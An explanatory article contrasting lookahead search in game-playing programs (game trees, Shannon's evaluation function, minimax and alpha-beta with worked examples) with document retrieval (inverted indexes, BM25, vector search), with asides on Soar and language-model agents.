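# Search as lookahead in game-playing AI, and how it differs from information retrieval

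## Positions, moves and game trees

The word "search" has two common meanings in computing. Searching the web or a mailbox means finding existing items that match a query, which computer scientists call information retrieval, or just retrieval. A chess program searches by working through moves it could play, replies the opponent could make and further moves after those, then picking a move by comparing where the sequences lead. Clearer names for this second kind of search are lookahead and tree search.

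The Computer History Museum makes the same distinction in an essay on games and AI, though it adds that a web search engine may also use search in the AI sense, so one product can involve both. A phrase like "searching for the best move" can suggest that the best move is stored somewhere, which is false for most chess positions. It is easiest to see what the program does in a game small enough to draw in full.

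### Noughts and crosses

A *position*, or state, is everything about a game at one moment that affects how it can continue. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), that means the contents of the nine squares and whose turn it is. A *legal move* is any move the rules allow in that position, here a mark on any empty square. One move by one player has its own name, a *ply*, because chess players often count a turn by White and a turn by Black together as one move, as Fleck points out in the university lecture notes *Games 1*.

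A *game tree* contains all the positions that play can reach from a starting position, with moves as the branches. In tic-tac-toe, the empty board is at the top. Below it are nine boards, one for each first move by X, and below each of those are eight more, one for each reply by O. The *branching factor* is the average number of legal moves in a position. A line of play stops at a *terminal position*, where the rules end the game. In tic-tac-toe, that is a position with three in a row or a full board.

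If every game of tic-tac-toe filled the board, there would be 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 possible games. Some games end sooner, so the true number is 255,168. Yong and Yong (2019), in *An estimation method for game complexity*, break it down by length: 1,440 games last five plies, 5,328 last six, 47,952 last seven, 72,576 last eight and 127,872 last all nine. The five-ply figure is easy to check by hand. X must complete one of eight lines and can fill its three squares in six orders, while O can place two marks among the other six squares in 6 × 5 = 30 ways, which gives 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440 games.

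Different games often pass through the same position. In noughts and crosses, X can take the centre and then the bottom right, or the bottom right and then the centre, and if O takes the top left in between, the resulting board is the same. Chess players call this a transposition. Because of transpositions, a game tree contains far fewer distinct positions than sequences of moves, and a program that stores its earlier results can avoid repeating work.

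The *value* of a position is the result a given player can expect from it, assuming a given quality of play. Here, a win for X counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If neither player ever makes a mistake, the empty board has value 0, because each side can force a draw. If both players choose squares at random, X wins about 58% of games and O about 29%, so the empty board has a value of about 0.30 for X.

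### The size of the chess tree

A chess position includes more than where the pieces stand. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) also included whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides whether castling is still legal), the last move (which decides whether a pawn may capture *en passant*), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (which matters for the fifty-move draw rule).

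The usual figure for the branching factor of chess is about 35. Fleck uses it, and so does *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025), which puts a typical game at about 80 plies. A program that looks a fixed number of plies ahead then faces this many lines of play:

| Plies ahead | Calculation | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 35^2 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 35^4 | 1,500,625 |
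| 6 | 35^6 | 1,838,265,625 |

Six plies, or three turns for each player, already produce about 1.8 billion lines. Each line ends in a *leaf*, a position where the program stops looking further, whether or not the game is over. In general, a tree of width w and depth d has w^d leaves, according to Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2020).

The figure of 35 is a rather loose convention. Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, counted the legal moves in 3,011 games played by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The number starts at 20, climbs to about 40 over some 20 moves, and falls back to 20 over the next 20 or so as pieces leave the board. In games between Stockfish and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, the average was about 25. With 25 in place of 35, six plies give 244 million lines. That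 is far fewer, but searching to the end of the game is still impractical because every further ply multiplies the total by 25.

Shannon estimated the number of complete games by assuming about 30 legal moves per position. One move by White and one by Black then allow roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs allows 1,000^40, or 10^120. He called the figure conservative, because human players resign after about 40 moves, while a machine would have to calculate on to checkmate. He wrote that a machine calculating one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to make its first move; the division gives about 10^106 years. Fleck's estimate, with 35 moves per position and 100 plies, is 10^154. For comparison, Yong and Yong put the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10^80.

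Nobody can list the games in a tree of this kind, but sampling can estimate their number. Yong and Yong play a game of random legal moves, count the options at each ply, and multiply those counts together. In noughts and crosses, a nine-ply game gives 362,880 and a five-ply game gives 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120. The average over many random games approaches the true count, because a game that random play reaches one time in X contributes X whenever it occurs. Ten trials of 2,000 noughts and crosses games each gave estimates between 248,988 and 260,562, close to the correct 255,168. The same method gives about 8 × 10^28 games for Connect Four and 6 × 10^54 for Othello.

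### Looking ahead, then evaluating

Shannon considered two ways for a machine to play perfect chess. The first was to follow every line to the end of the game and work backwards from the results. This would work in principle because chess has no dice or hidden information, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play. But the machine would have to search the whole tree. The second was pure retrieval, in which the machine would look up its move in a "dictionary" that listed every possible position with the correct move. Shannon estimated that there were roughly 10^43 possible positions, far fewer than the 10^120 lines of play in the tree but still too many for such a dictionary to be practical.

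His practical proposal was to look a few moves ahead, stop, and estimate. The estimate comes from an *evaluation function*, a rule that gives a position a number without playing it out. His example, seen from White's side, gives each feature of the position a weight, multiplies that weight by White's count minus Black's count, and adds up the results to get a number f:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
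| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Available legal move | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns tend to be weak, so they count against the side that has them. Suppose White has an extra rook, Black has two extra pawns, and White has ten more legal moves, with everything else equal. Then f = 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, a sizable advantage for White. The king has a weight of 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon described the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as rough guesses.

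The machine lists its legal moves, then the replies to each, and so on to a chosen depth. It applies f to the positions at the end and carries the values back up the tree, assuming that the opponent will choose the replies worst for White. Plaat calls this combination of search and evaluation the search-eval architecture and notes that it was still used in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

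Shannon did not expect the simplest version to play well. Looking three moves ahead for each side required about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond each, a very optimistic speed for 1950. He contrasted this with an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud over a position. One master considered 16 lines and 44 positions in all before choosing a move. So Shannon also sketched a selective program, which would follow checks, captures and threats a long way and drop pointless lines early.

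### Policies and neural networks

A selective program needs a rule for choosing which moves to examine. Such a rule is now called a *policy*, and it gives each legal move in a position a probability of being played. The crudest policy gives every move the same probability, which is 1/20 for each of White's 20 possible first moves. Shannon played a few games against a machine that chose moves this way and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. A good policy puts most of the probability on a few moves. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study of variant rules for chess, starts from the observation that a top player would seriously consider far fewer moves than the rules permit, and uses a network's move probabilities to measure how many serious candidates a position offers.

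In current programs, both policies and evaluation functions are usually neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as codes for what stands on each of the 64 squares. These pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer outputs a single number if the network estimates value, or one probability per move if it is a policy. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program takes a position and the desired output, such as the result of the game the position came from, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly.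 It repeats this for millions of positions. The trained network can then produce outputs for positions that were not in the examples, but the quality of those outputs depends heavily on the examples.

### Measuring playing strength

Comparisons between programs usually rely on the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

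E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a player rated 2,000 against one rated 1,800. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, so E = 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. A gap of 400 points gives about 0.91. After each game a rating moves by a constant, say 20, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. The weaker player here would gain about 15 points for a win and lose about 5 for a defeat.

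Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula. Adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction, so ratings from two groups that rarely play each other have no common zero. Barthelemy put the best chess programs close to 4,000 in 2023 and Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player, at around 2,900, but programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs. The best programs would undoubtedly beat Carlsen, but the 1,100-point difference does not measure the gap between them as it would within one group.

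### How "search" became the word

Shannon wrote of exploring "variations", the chess player's term for lines of play. The broader vocabulary of search owes much to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes a program that considered only some of the legal moves. It proposed moves separately for each of its goals, such as keeping the material balance or controlling the centre. Such rules of thumb, which usually help but sometimes mislead, are called heuristics. According to the Computer History Museum, Newell and Simon also combined search with heuristics in their early programs for other kinds of problem, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver.

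Newell and Simon turned the practice into a general claim, the *heuristic search hypothesis*, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed version of their Turing Award lecture. They proposed that an intelligent system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". A symbol structure can be an equation, a sentence in logic or a coded chess position. On this account, stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. To solve AX + B = CX + D, one could generate numbers and test each one. A better generator rearranges the equation step by step and reaches the answer without trying any wrong steps, so its tree has a single branch.

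Newell and Simon concluded from such cases that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, since a system that knows enough goes almost directly to its goal. They noted that grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, while programs examined up to a million, and they thought computing speed alone was an unpromising route to good chess. Deep Blue's victory two decades later is evidence against their view of speed, since the Computer History Museum attributes it mainly to faster hardware with many custom processors.

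Chess fits Newell and Simon's scheme a little awkwardly, as they admitted in an aside. There is a test for checkmate, but no known generator produces a strategy that forces it against every defence. The rules do generate the legal moves, so a player has the complete list before starting to think. The purpose of search in chess, they wrote, is therefore to evaluate the candidate moves, not to generate them.

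## How finding a document differs from choosing a move

A document search program, like a chess player, starts with a given set of candidates, but it can evaluate each one without working out what would happen next. According to The Noisy Channel's blog post *What Is (Not) Search?*, the program usually returns several documents, which may match the query to different degrees.

### Building the index

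A document search program does much of its work before anyone types a query. It collects the texts, splits them into words and builds an *inverted index*, which lists, for each word, the documents that contain it and how often it appears in each. The index at the back of a book similarly lists the pages where a word appears.

Take a collection of three very short documents:

| Document | Text | Length in words |
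|---|---|---|
| A | keep the rook active in a rook endgame | 8 |
| B | king and pawn endgame | 4 |
| C | how to win endings with castles | 6 |

The index lists A (twice) under "rook", A (once) and B (once) under "endgame", and C (once) under "castles". Given the query "rook endgame", the program reads the lists for those two words and merges them to get A and B, without looking at C. This saves little work with three documents, but with a billion web pages the program can ignore nearly all of them. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, point out that a scoring formula suits an inverted index if documents containing none of the query's words need no calculation.

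### Scoring by shared words

The program still has to decide whether A or B comes first. A standard formula for this is BM25, also called Okapi weighting after the system that first used it:

score(d, q) = sum over each word t in q of IDF(t) × tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| d, q | The document and the query | A, B or C; "rook endgame" |
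| tf | How often the word t occurs in d | 2 for "rook" in A |
| L, Lavg | The length of d, and the average length | 8 for A; average 6 |
| N | The number of documents | 3 |
| n | The number of documents containing t | 1 for "rook", 2 for "endgame" |
| k1 | How much repeated words add | 1.2 |
| b | How strongly length counts | 0.75 |

Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. "Rook" gets ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.981 and "endgame" gets ln(1 + 1.5/2.5) = 0.470. For document A, the length-dependent part of the denominator is 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 8/6) = 1.5. "Rook" therefore contributes 0.981 × 2 × 2.2/3.5 = 1.233, "endgame" contributes 0.470 × 2.2/2.5 = 0.414, and A scores 1.647. Document B is shorter than average, so the length-dependent part is only 0.9. B matches only "endgame" and scores 0.470 × 2.2/1.9 = 0.544.

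Each repetition of a word adds less to a document's score. In a document as long as A, one "rook" multiplies the word's weight by 0.88, two multiply it by 1.26 and ten by 1.91, and the factor never exceeds 2.2. The values of k1 and b here are conventional. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a page from an online textbook, recommends tuning them on a test collection and otherwise choosing k1 between 1.2 and 2.

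The "1 +" in the IDF formula matters in a collection this small. Some versions leave it out, and Stanford NLP warns that any word occurring in more than half the documents then gets a negative weight. "Endgame" occurs in two of the three documents, so its weight would be ln 0.6 = −0.51. Document B would score −0.59 and rank below C, which contains neither query word.

BM25 grew out of an attempt to estimate a probability. Robertson and Zaragoza start from the probability that a document is relevant, in the sense that the user would like to be pointed to it. Listing documents in decreasing order of that probability gives the best results the available data allow, under assumptions they set out, and they call this the probability ranking principle. They convert the probability to odds and drop every factor that is the same for all documents, since only the order matters. They then assume that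 words occur independently of one another among the relevant documents, and again among the irrelevant ones. Taking logarithms leaves a sum with one weight w for each query word that the document contains:

w = ln [ P(tf | relevant) × P(0 | irrelevant) / (P(tf | irrelevant) × P(0 | relevant)) ]

Here P(tf | relevant) is the probability that a relevant document contains the word exactly tf times, and P(0 | relevant) is the probability that it lacks the word. Suppose a word occurs twice in 10% of relevant documents and 1% of irrelevant ones, and is missing from 40% of relevant documents and 90% of irrelevant ones. Two occurrences then get a weight of ln(0.10 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.40)) = ln 22.5, or about 3.1. Nobody knows these percentages when a new query arrives, so BM25 relies on quantities that a program can count.

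The independence assumption is plainly false for words like "rook" and "endgame". Robertson and Zaragoza admit that it is arguable, but say that models of this type have proved robust in other fields despite similar violations. A's score of 1.647 is not a probability, because their derivation drops factors that would be needed to turn it back into one. Some of those factors would be very hard to estimate.

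### Scoring by learned vectors

Document C scores zero, although "castle" is an informal name for a rook and an "ending" is an endgame. A person who typed "rook endgame" would probably prefer C to B. Vector search can match texts that share no words. It uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Training adjusts the network so that a query's vector is close to the vectors of texts that answer it and far from those of other texts.

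Real vectors usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose a network outputs only two, and gives the query (0.8, 0.6), A (0.6, 0.8), B (0, 1) and C (1, 0). Each vector has length 1, so multiplying the matching numbers of two vectors and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way. For the query and A, the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

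| Document | BM25 score | BM25 rank | Vector similarity | Vector rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.647 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| B | 0.544 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
| C | 0 | not listed | 0.80 | 2 |

Finally, the system sorts the documents by score and shows the user the top of the list. Many systems combine vector and word-matching scores, because vector comparison finds paraphrases while word matching is more dependable for names, part numbers and other exact strings.

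### Choosing a move instead

Suppose a chess program is playing White, and its queen can capture a pawn defended by a black rook. If material is level beforehand, the position right after the capture is worth +1 to White under Shannon's weights. If Black then takes the queen, the position is worth 1 − 9 = −8. A quiet move that keeps material level is worth 0. A program that scored only the position right after White's move would choose the capture, but one that also considered Black's reply would reject it. Document search has no counterpart to considering an opponent's reply.

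| | Finding a document | Choosing a move by lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Stored before the query arrives | Positions generated from the rules as the program goes |
| What the score measures | Relevance to the query | The expected result once the opponent has replied |
| Dependence on other items | Each document scored separately, using some statistics of the whole collection | A position's value calculated from the positions that can follow it |
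| Opponent | None during the search | Picks the replies |
| Computing cost | Largely in advance, for collecting and indexing | Largely at the moment of choice, and multiplied by every extra ply |
| A wrong answer | An irrelevant document in the list, or a relevant one missing from it | A reply that refutes the move, perhaps many moves later |

Some of these differences are matters of degree. A document's score in a search depends partly on the other documents. If someone adds a fourth six-word text that contains "rook" but not "endgame", both words get a weight of ln 2 = 0.693, and A's score falls from 1.647 to 1.481 while B's rises from 0.544 to 0.803, though neither text has changed. The formula rests on Robertson and Zaragoza's assumption that a document's relevance, unlike its score, is "assessable without reference to other documents". They call this assumption arguable, since a user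 may see the point of one document only after reading another. A second copy of an article is also of little use to someone who has just read the first. But these are all effects of one document in a collection on another, and no document's score depends on a sequence of events that would follow from choosing it.

Lookahead does not require an opponent. A program solving a sliding-tile puzzle has none, but it still looks ahead and values each move by its best continuation. A search engine does have opponents in a sense, because some people write web pages to rank highly. But they change the collection between queries, and the engine does not have to anticipate a countermove to each ranking when it scores a page.

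The row on cost covers only the lookahead. Training a neural network for chess also takes a great deal of computing before the first game, much as building an index does before the first query. The two tasks differ in how the work grows once a query arrives or a move is due. According to Rao's *From IR to Search and Beyond*, search engines in the early 2000s were already answering some 25 million web queries an hour, or about 7,000 a second. They could do so because each query reused an existing index. In chess, there are over a billion lines within six plies, and most middlegame positions are new, so a program can reuse little work from earlier games.

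Errors in document retrieval and chess differ in how easy they are to discover. A reader can see that a listed document is irrelevant, but no one will notice that a relevant document is missing unless they already know it exists. A bad chess move has a definite refutation, and the opponent has an incentive to find it. If the opponent overlooks it, the player may win and never learn that the move was a mistake.

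### Why similar positions can have opposite values

A program that chose moves by retrieval alone would find the most similar position in a large collection of games and play whatever a strong player played there. This method is limited because similarity in appearance is a poor guide to a position's value. In Go, two players place stones on the 361 points of a grid and capture enemy stones by completely surrounding them. A surrounded group can still be safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can never fill both at once.

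Suppose White has surrounded a group of 20 black stones that has three empty points in a row inside it. If Black has a stone on the middle point, the group has an eye on either side and lives. If White has a stone there instead, Black can make only one eye and the group dies. Under Chinese scoring, where players count their stones and the points they surround, the group and its interior are worth 23 points, which go to Black if the group lives and to White if it dies. This changes the margin by 46 points, enough to turn a 5-point win for Black into a 41-point loss.

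These two boards differ on one point out of 361. If each board has 200 stones and a program codes black stones as 1, white stones as −1 and empty points as 0, the cosine between the two boards is (199 − 1)/200 = 0.99. The example vectors for the query and document A were less similar, with a cosine of 0.96.

A small change in a position can change the result of a game, but a small change in a text usually doesn't affect its relevance, even when it reverses the meaning. "Rook endgames are usually drawn" and "rook endgames are not usually drawn" contradict each other, but both are relevant to someone who wants to read about rook endgames.

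A network could learn vectors that place the two Go boards far apart, but it would have to be trained on something connected with game results and detect that the middle stone decides whether the group lives. Boards with nearby vectors would then have similar expected results, so the network would be close to an evaluation function. One Go program does retrieve similar past positions, but it gives them to a network as extra information instead of simply copying the moves played in them.

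### When retrieval walks a graph

Some vector search resembles game search in that it proceeds step by step. Comparing a query with a billion vectors one at a time is slow, so many systems link each stored vector to some of its near neighbours and follow the links. A widely used index of this kind is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). In the simplest form of the search, the program starts at some vector, moves to the linked neighbour closest to the query, and repeats until no neighbour is closer than the current vector.

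In the three-document example, suppose B links to C and C links to A. The program starts at B (similarity 0.60), moves to C (0.80) and then to A (0.96), where it stops. Without the link from C to A, it would have stopped at C and missed the best document. This is also search in the AI sense, because the program explores a graph step by step, follows a rule of thumb and can get stuck.

In vector search, however, the vectors and links exist before the query. The program can measure how close each vector is to the query as soon as it reaches it, and vectors it visits later can't make that one a worse match. The white queen's capture of the pawn had no such fixed score, because its value depended on the moves that followed. Vector search also returns the item it has reached, whereas a chess program that has examined a line six plies deep returns only the first move, and the opponent may never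 allow the rest.

Lookahead and retrieval can both involve a graph and a choice from a set of candidates, but they differ in two ways. A lookahead program constructs positions that need not be stored anywhere, and it judges a move by what can follow from it. The program's answer may not show which process produced it. A program with Shannon's dictionary would play by pure retrieval, but somebody would still have had to work out the entries, most likely by lookahead.

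### Soar's two kinds of search

Soar combines search and retrieval in one program, and its researchers gave the two processes separate names. Soar, whose development began in the early 1980s, is a cognitive architecture, meaning fixed machinery on which people can build agents for many different tasks. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) explains that Soar treats every task as a search in a *problem space*, which consists of states and of operators that turn one state into another. For a sliding-tile puzzle, the states are arrangements of the tiles and an operator slides one tile. Soar's long-term memory consists of if-then rules called productions. When the "if" part of a rule matches the contents of working memory, the rule fires and adds its "then" part to working memory. Newell and colleagues describe this firing as retrieval.

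In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, the Soar researchers Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) describe two kinds of search. They call the matching and firing of rules "knowledge search", or k-search, because the program is searching its stored knowledge. They call moving through a problem space "problem-space search", or ps-search. They also treat both as retrieval, describing what the program works out in a problem space as "ps-retrievable" knowledge, so their terms don't divide the two processes into search and retrieval.

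Rosenbloom and colleagues contrast firing rules with problem-space search. Firing rules only accumulates knowledge, and it is fast enough for the program to fire every rule that matches. Problem-space search is selective and slow, but it lets the program consider alternatives and construct information that no set of rules would supply directly in the current situation. They write that, given enough resources, search can reach any knowledge the system has in principle.

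*A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) describes how Soar alternates between retrieval and lookahead search. Soar first fires every rule that matches, and some of these rules supply preferences, such as that one operator is better than another. If the preferences settle the choice, Soar acts on them. If several operators remain tied, it sets a goal of breaking the tie. If it also lacks the knowledge to evaluate the tied operators, by default it applies them in a lookahead search and compares the results.

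The demonstration uses column subtraction problems such as 22 − 3. One version gives Soar nine basic operators, including writing down a difference, borrowing from the next column and moving left, and proposes all nine at every step. At first Soar has no knowledge of which to choose, and its problem solving is long and full of subgoals. It stores the outcome of each subgoal as a new rule, a process called chunking. After learning, it no longer has to stop and compare operators before selecting one. On 22 − 3 it is then interrupted only when an operator is not yet applicable, as when it must borrow before it can subtract 3 from 2. The 1989 paper describes chunking as converting problem-space search into knowledge search.

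The conversion does not always save time, because retrieval can take longer than the reasoning it replaces. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured Soar on eight tasks before and after chunking. The number of actions fell on every task, by factors of about 5 to 14. The total time spent matching rules fell about tenfold on a set of logic problems, but it rose on four of the eight tasks. The worst was a magic-square puzzle, where Soar needed 6.6 times fewer actions but each one took 25 times as long, so the whole task took four times as long. Such slowdowns were uncommon, as the researchers had found only these four among several dozen tasks.

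Matching a rule can itself require a search. Tambe and colleagues give the example of a rule that looks for a path of length two from the current position. If memory records that B connects to C, D and E, and that C and D connect to A, the matcher tries the three links from B and then extends two of them to A. The matcher builds a small tree of partial matches, much as a graph index explores a network of stored vectors. They call this k-search "in order to distinguish it from problem space search". Knowledge can steer Soar's moves through a problem space, for instance by ruling out an operator, but matching always runs to completion, and nothing Soar has learned about the task can redirect it.

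Soar's retrieval is looser than looking up a document. Its rules contain variables, which the program fills in from the current situation as it retrieves, and Newell and colleagues describe the contents of working memory as always to some extent an adaptation of the past to the present. Later versions added memories that are more like an ordinary store. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes an agent that has to say when it last saw its mother's sister. It retrieves the aunt's identity from a memory for facts, then uses that to retrieve the most recent meeting from a memory for experiences. In this version a retrieval can itself be an operator, so the program may choose to look something up as one step in solving a problem, just as it might choose to move a block.

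### What "search" means for a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model chooses a series of steps towards a goal, much as a game-playing program chooses moves. The word "search" is ambiguous for these agents too, because an agent that "searches" may be sending queries to a search engine or exploring alternative lines of reasoning.

Search-R1, a method from 2025, trains a language model to pause while reasoning and write a search query. A search engine returns passages of text, which the model uses as it continues reasoning. The passages existed before the query, and the engine ranks them by how well they match it, whether or not they lead to a correct answer.

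AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search), which the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, searches in the game-playing sense. A program prompts a language model for a candidate solution, such as a piece of code, and scores it, for example by running tests. It then chooses whether to request a new candidate or an improved version of an earlier one. The model generates each candidate during the search, and the candidates form a tree. Because there is no opponent, the tree is more like that of a sliding-tile puzzle than that of chess.

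One agent can do both kinds of search, for instance by trying several approaches to a question and looking up information on the web during each. "The agent ran 40 searches" could therefore mean 40 queries to a search engine or 40 attempted solutions.

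## Minimax and alpha-beta: working back from replies to a move

Programmers call Shannon's way of carrying values back up the tree *minimax*, because one player picks the largest value and the other picks the smallest.

### The minimax rule

Let V(s) be the value of position s to the program, and let s′ stand for any position one legal move away from s.

| Position s | V(s) |
|---|---|
| Leaf | The evaluation function's estimate, or the actual result if the game is over |
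| Program to move | The largest V(s′) |
| Opponent to move | The smallest V(s′) |

The rule is recursive, because the value of a position depends on the values of the positions after it. A program can apply it by following one line down to a leaf, stepping back a ply, trying the next move there, and so on. This way, it needs to keep only the current line in memory, not the whole tree.

Take a position where the program has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program stops after the replies and evaluates the six leaves:

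| Program's move | Leaf after first reply | Leaf after second reply | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The opponent picks the smaller number in each row, so A is worth 4, B 2 and C 5, and the program plays C. A program that ranked the leaves as a search engine ranks pages would put the 9 at the top and play B to reach it. The opponent would then choose the other reply, and the program would get 2, the lowest of the six values.

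Fleck describes assuming an optimal opponent as planning for the worst case, and recommends it for a program that has no model of its opponent's mistakes. A good model could change the choice of move. Suppose the opponent finds the better reply with probability p, whatever the program plays. Then A is worth 7 − 3p on average, B is worth 9 − 7p and C is worth 6 − p. All three are worth 5.5 at p = ½. B is the best move if p is lower, and C is the best if p is higher. But C is the only move that guarantees at least 5, provided the leaf values are right.

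Many programs use negamax, a shorter form of the rule, which Plaat mentions as equivalent. It values each position for the player about to move. The sign flips between players because one player's gain is the other's loss, so V(s) is always the largest −V(s′). After move B, the opponent chooses between −2 and −9 and takes −2, which is worth 2 to the program.

### Skipping leaves with alpha-beta

Plain minimax examines every leaf, but the *alpha-beta* algorithm finds the same value for the starting position while skipping some of them. It tracks two bounds based on the moves examined so far: alpha, the highest value the program can guarantee itself, and beta, the lowest value the opponent can hold the program to. Alpha starts at −∞ and beta at +∞. If alpha reaches or passes beta in some position, the program stops examining that position (a cutoff).

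Here is the search of the example tree in the order A, B, C:

| Leaf examined | Alpha | Beta | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, after A | −∞ | 4 | A is worth at most 4 |
| 7, after A | −∞ | 4 | A is worth 4, so alpha becomes 4 |
| 2, after B | 4 | 2 | B is worth at most 2, so the program skips the 9 |
| 6, after C | 4 | 6 | C is worth at most 6 |
| 5, after C | 4 | 5 | C is worth 5, so alpha becomes 5 |

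The skipped leaf cannot change the choice. Once the opponent has a reply to B worth 2, B is worth 2 or less. If the skipped leaf were worth 1,000 instead of 9, the opponent would avoid it and B would still be worth 2. If it were worth −1,000, the opponent would choose it and B would be worth −1,000. A is worth 4, so the program will not play B in either case.

If the program examines the moves in the order C, A, B, it skips two leaves. It examines both replies to C and sets alpha to 5. The first reply to A is worth 4, so A cannot beat C and the program skips the 7. The first reply to B is worth 2, so the program also skips the 9. In the order B, A, C, it would skip nothing, because each move is better than the one before. The order of the replies matters too, since the program would have to examine both replies to B if it looked at the 9 before the 2.

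Beta never causes a cutoff in this tree, because a beta cutoff requires a third ply. Suppose the program had another move after each reply, and had already found that the first reply to C was worth 6. Beta would then be 6 while the program examined the second reply. If its first move there led to a leaf worth 8, the second reply would be worth at least 8 to the program. The opponent would prefer the first reply, so the program could skip its other moves after the second.

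Alpha-beta saves work partly by not computing the exact values of the moves it rejects. When it searches the moves in the order C, A, B, it establishes only that A is worth at most 4 and B at most 2. Getting exact values for several moves requires extra search. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements by the engine's developers, reports tests in which version 15.1 was 97 Elo points weaker when asked for its two best lines instead of one, and 235 points weaker when asked for five.

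### How much alpha-beta can save

In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the fewest leaves that alpha-beta can examine. If every position has b legal moves and the program looks d plies ahead, the minimum is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. The Chess Programming Wiki credits Michael Levin with the same result in 1961.

Plaat explains the formula through a two-part proof that a position is worth V. The first part shows that the program can get at least V. It needs only one good move at each of the program's turns, but it must cover every reply. The second part shows that the opponent can keep the program from getting more than V, so it must cover every program move but needs only one good reply to each. In each part, the number of lines multiplies by b on only about half the plies. The formula subtracts 1 because the two parts share one leaf,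 at the end of the line where both sides play their best moves.

The example tree works the same way, although it has three moves at the top and two replies to each. Showing that C is worth at least 5 requires both of its leaves, 6 and 5. Showing that the program can't get more than 5 requires one leaf under each move (4, 2 and 5). The 5 is in both lists, so the total is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 leaves, which is how many alpha-beta examined in the order C, A, B.

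For chess, with 35 moves per position:

| Plies ahead | Leaves, plain minimax | Leaves, alpha-beta at best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 5 | 52,521,875 | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 7 | 64,339,296,875 | 1,543,499 |

In the best case, alpha-beta examines 85,749 leaves at six plies instead of about 1.8 billion, or about 21,000 times fewer. The work grows unevenly: the sixth ply only doubles it, while the seventh multiplies it by 18. Over two plies the count grows about 35-fold, so alpha-beta can search roughly twice as deep as plain minimax with the same effort.

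In the worst case, alpha-beta saves nothing. It reaches the best case only if the first move it tries in each position is the best one or, where a cutoff is possible, good enough to cause one. According to Plaat, good programs try the best move first in more than 90% of positions.

### Trying the best move first

Alpha-beta prunes the most when it tries the best move first, but the program doesn't know the best move before it searches. The usual solution is *iterative deepening*. The program searches one ply ahead, then starts again with two, then three, until its time runs out. It stores the best move it found in each position in a table and tries that move first in the next search. If time runs out in the middle of a search, it can still play the best move from the last search it finished.

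Plaat calls the time spent on the shallower searches negligible, which is true of plain minimax. With 35 moves per position, the first five searches together add only 3% to the work of the sixth. With perfectly ordered alpha-beta, they examine 47,911 leaves, or 56% as many as the sixth search. The first six searches examine about 9% as many as the seventh. Even 56% more work is small compared with the effect of bad ordering, which can multiply the work by thousands.

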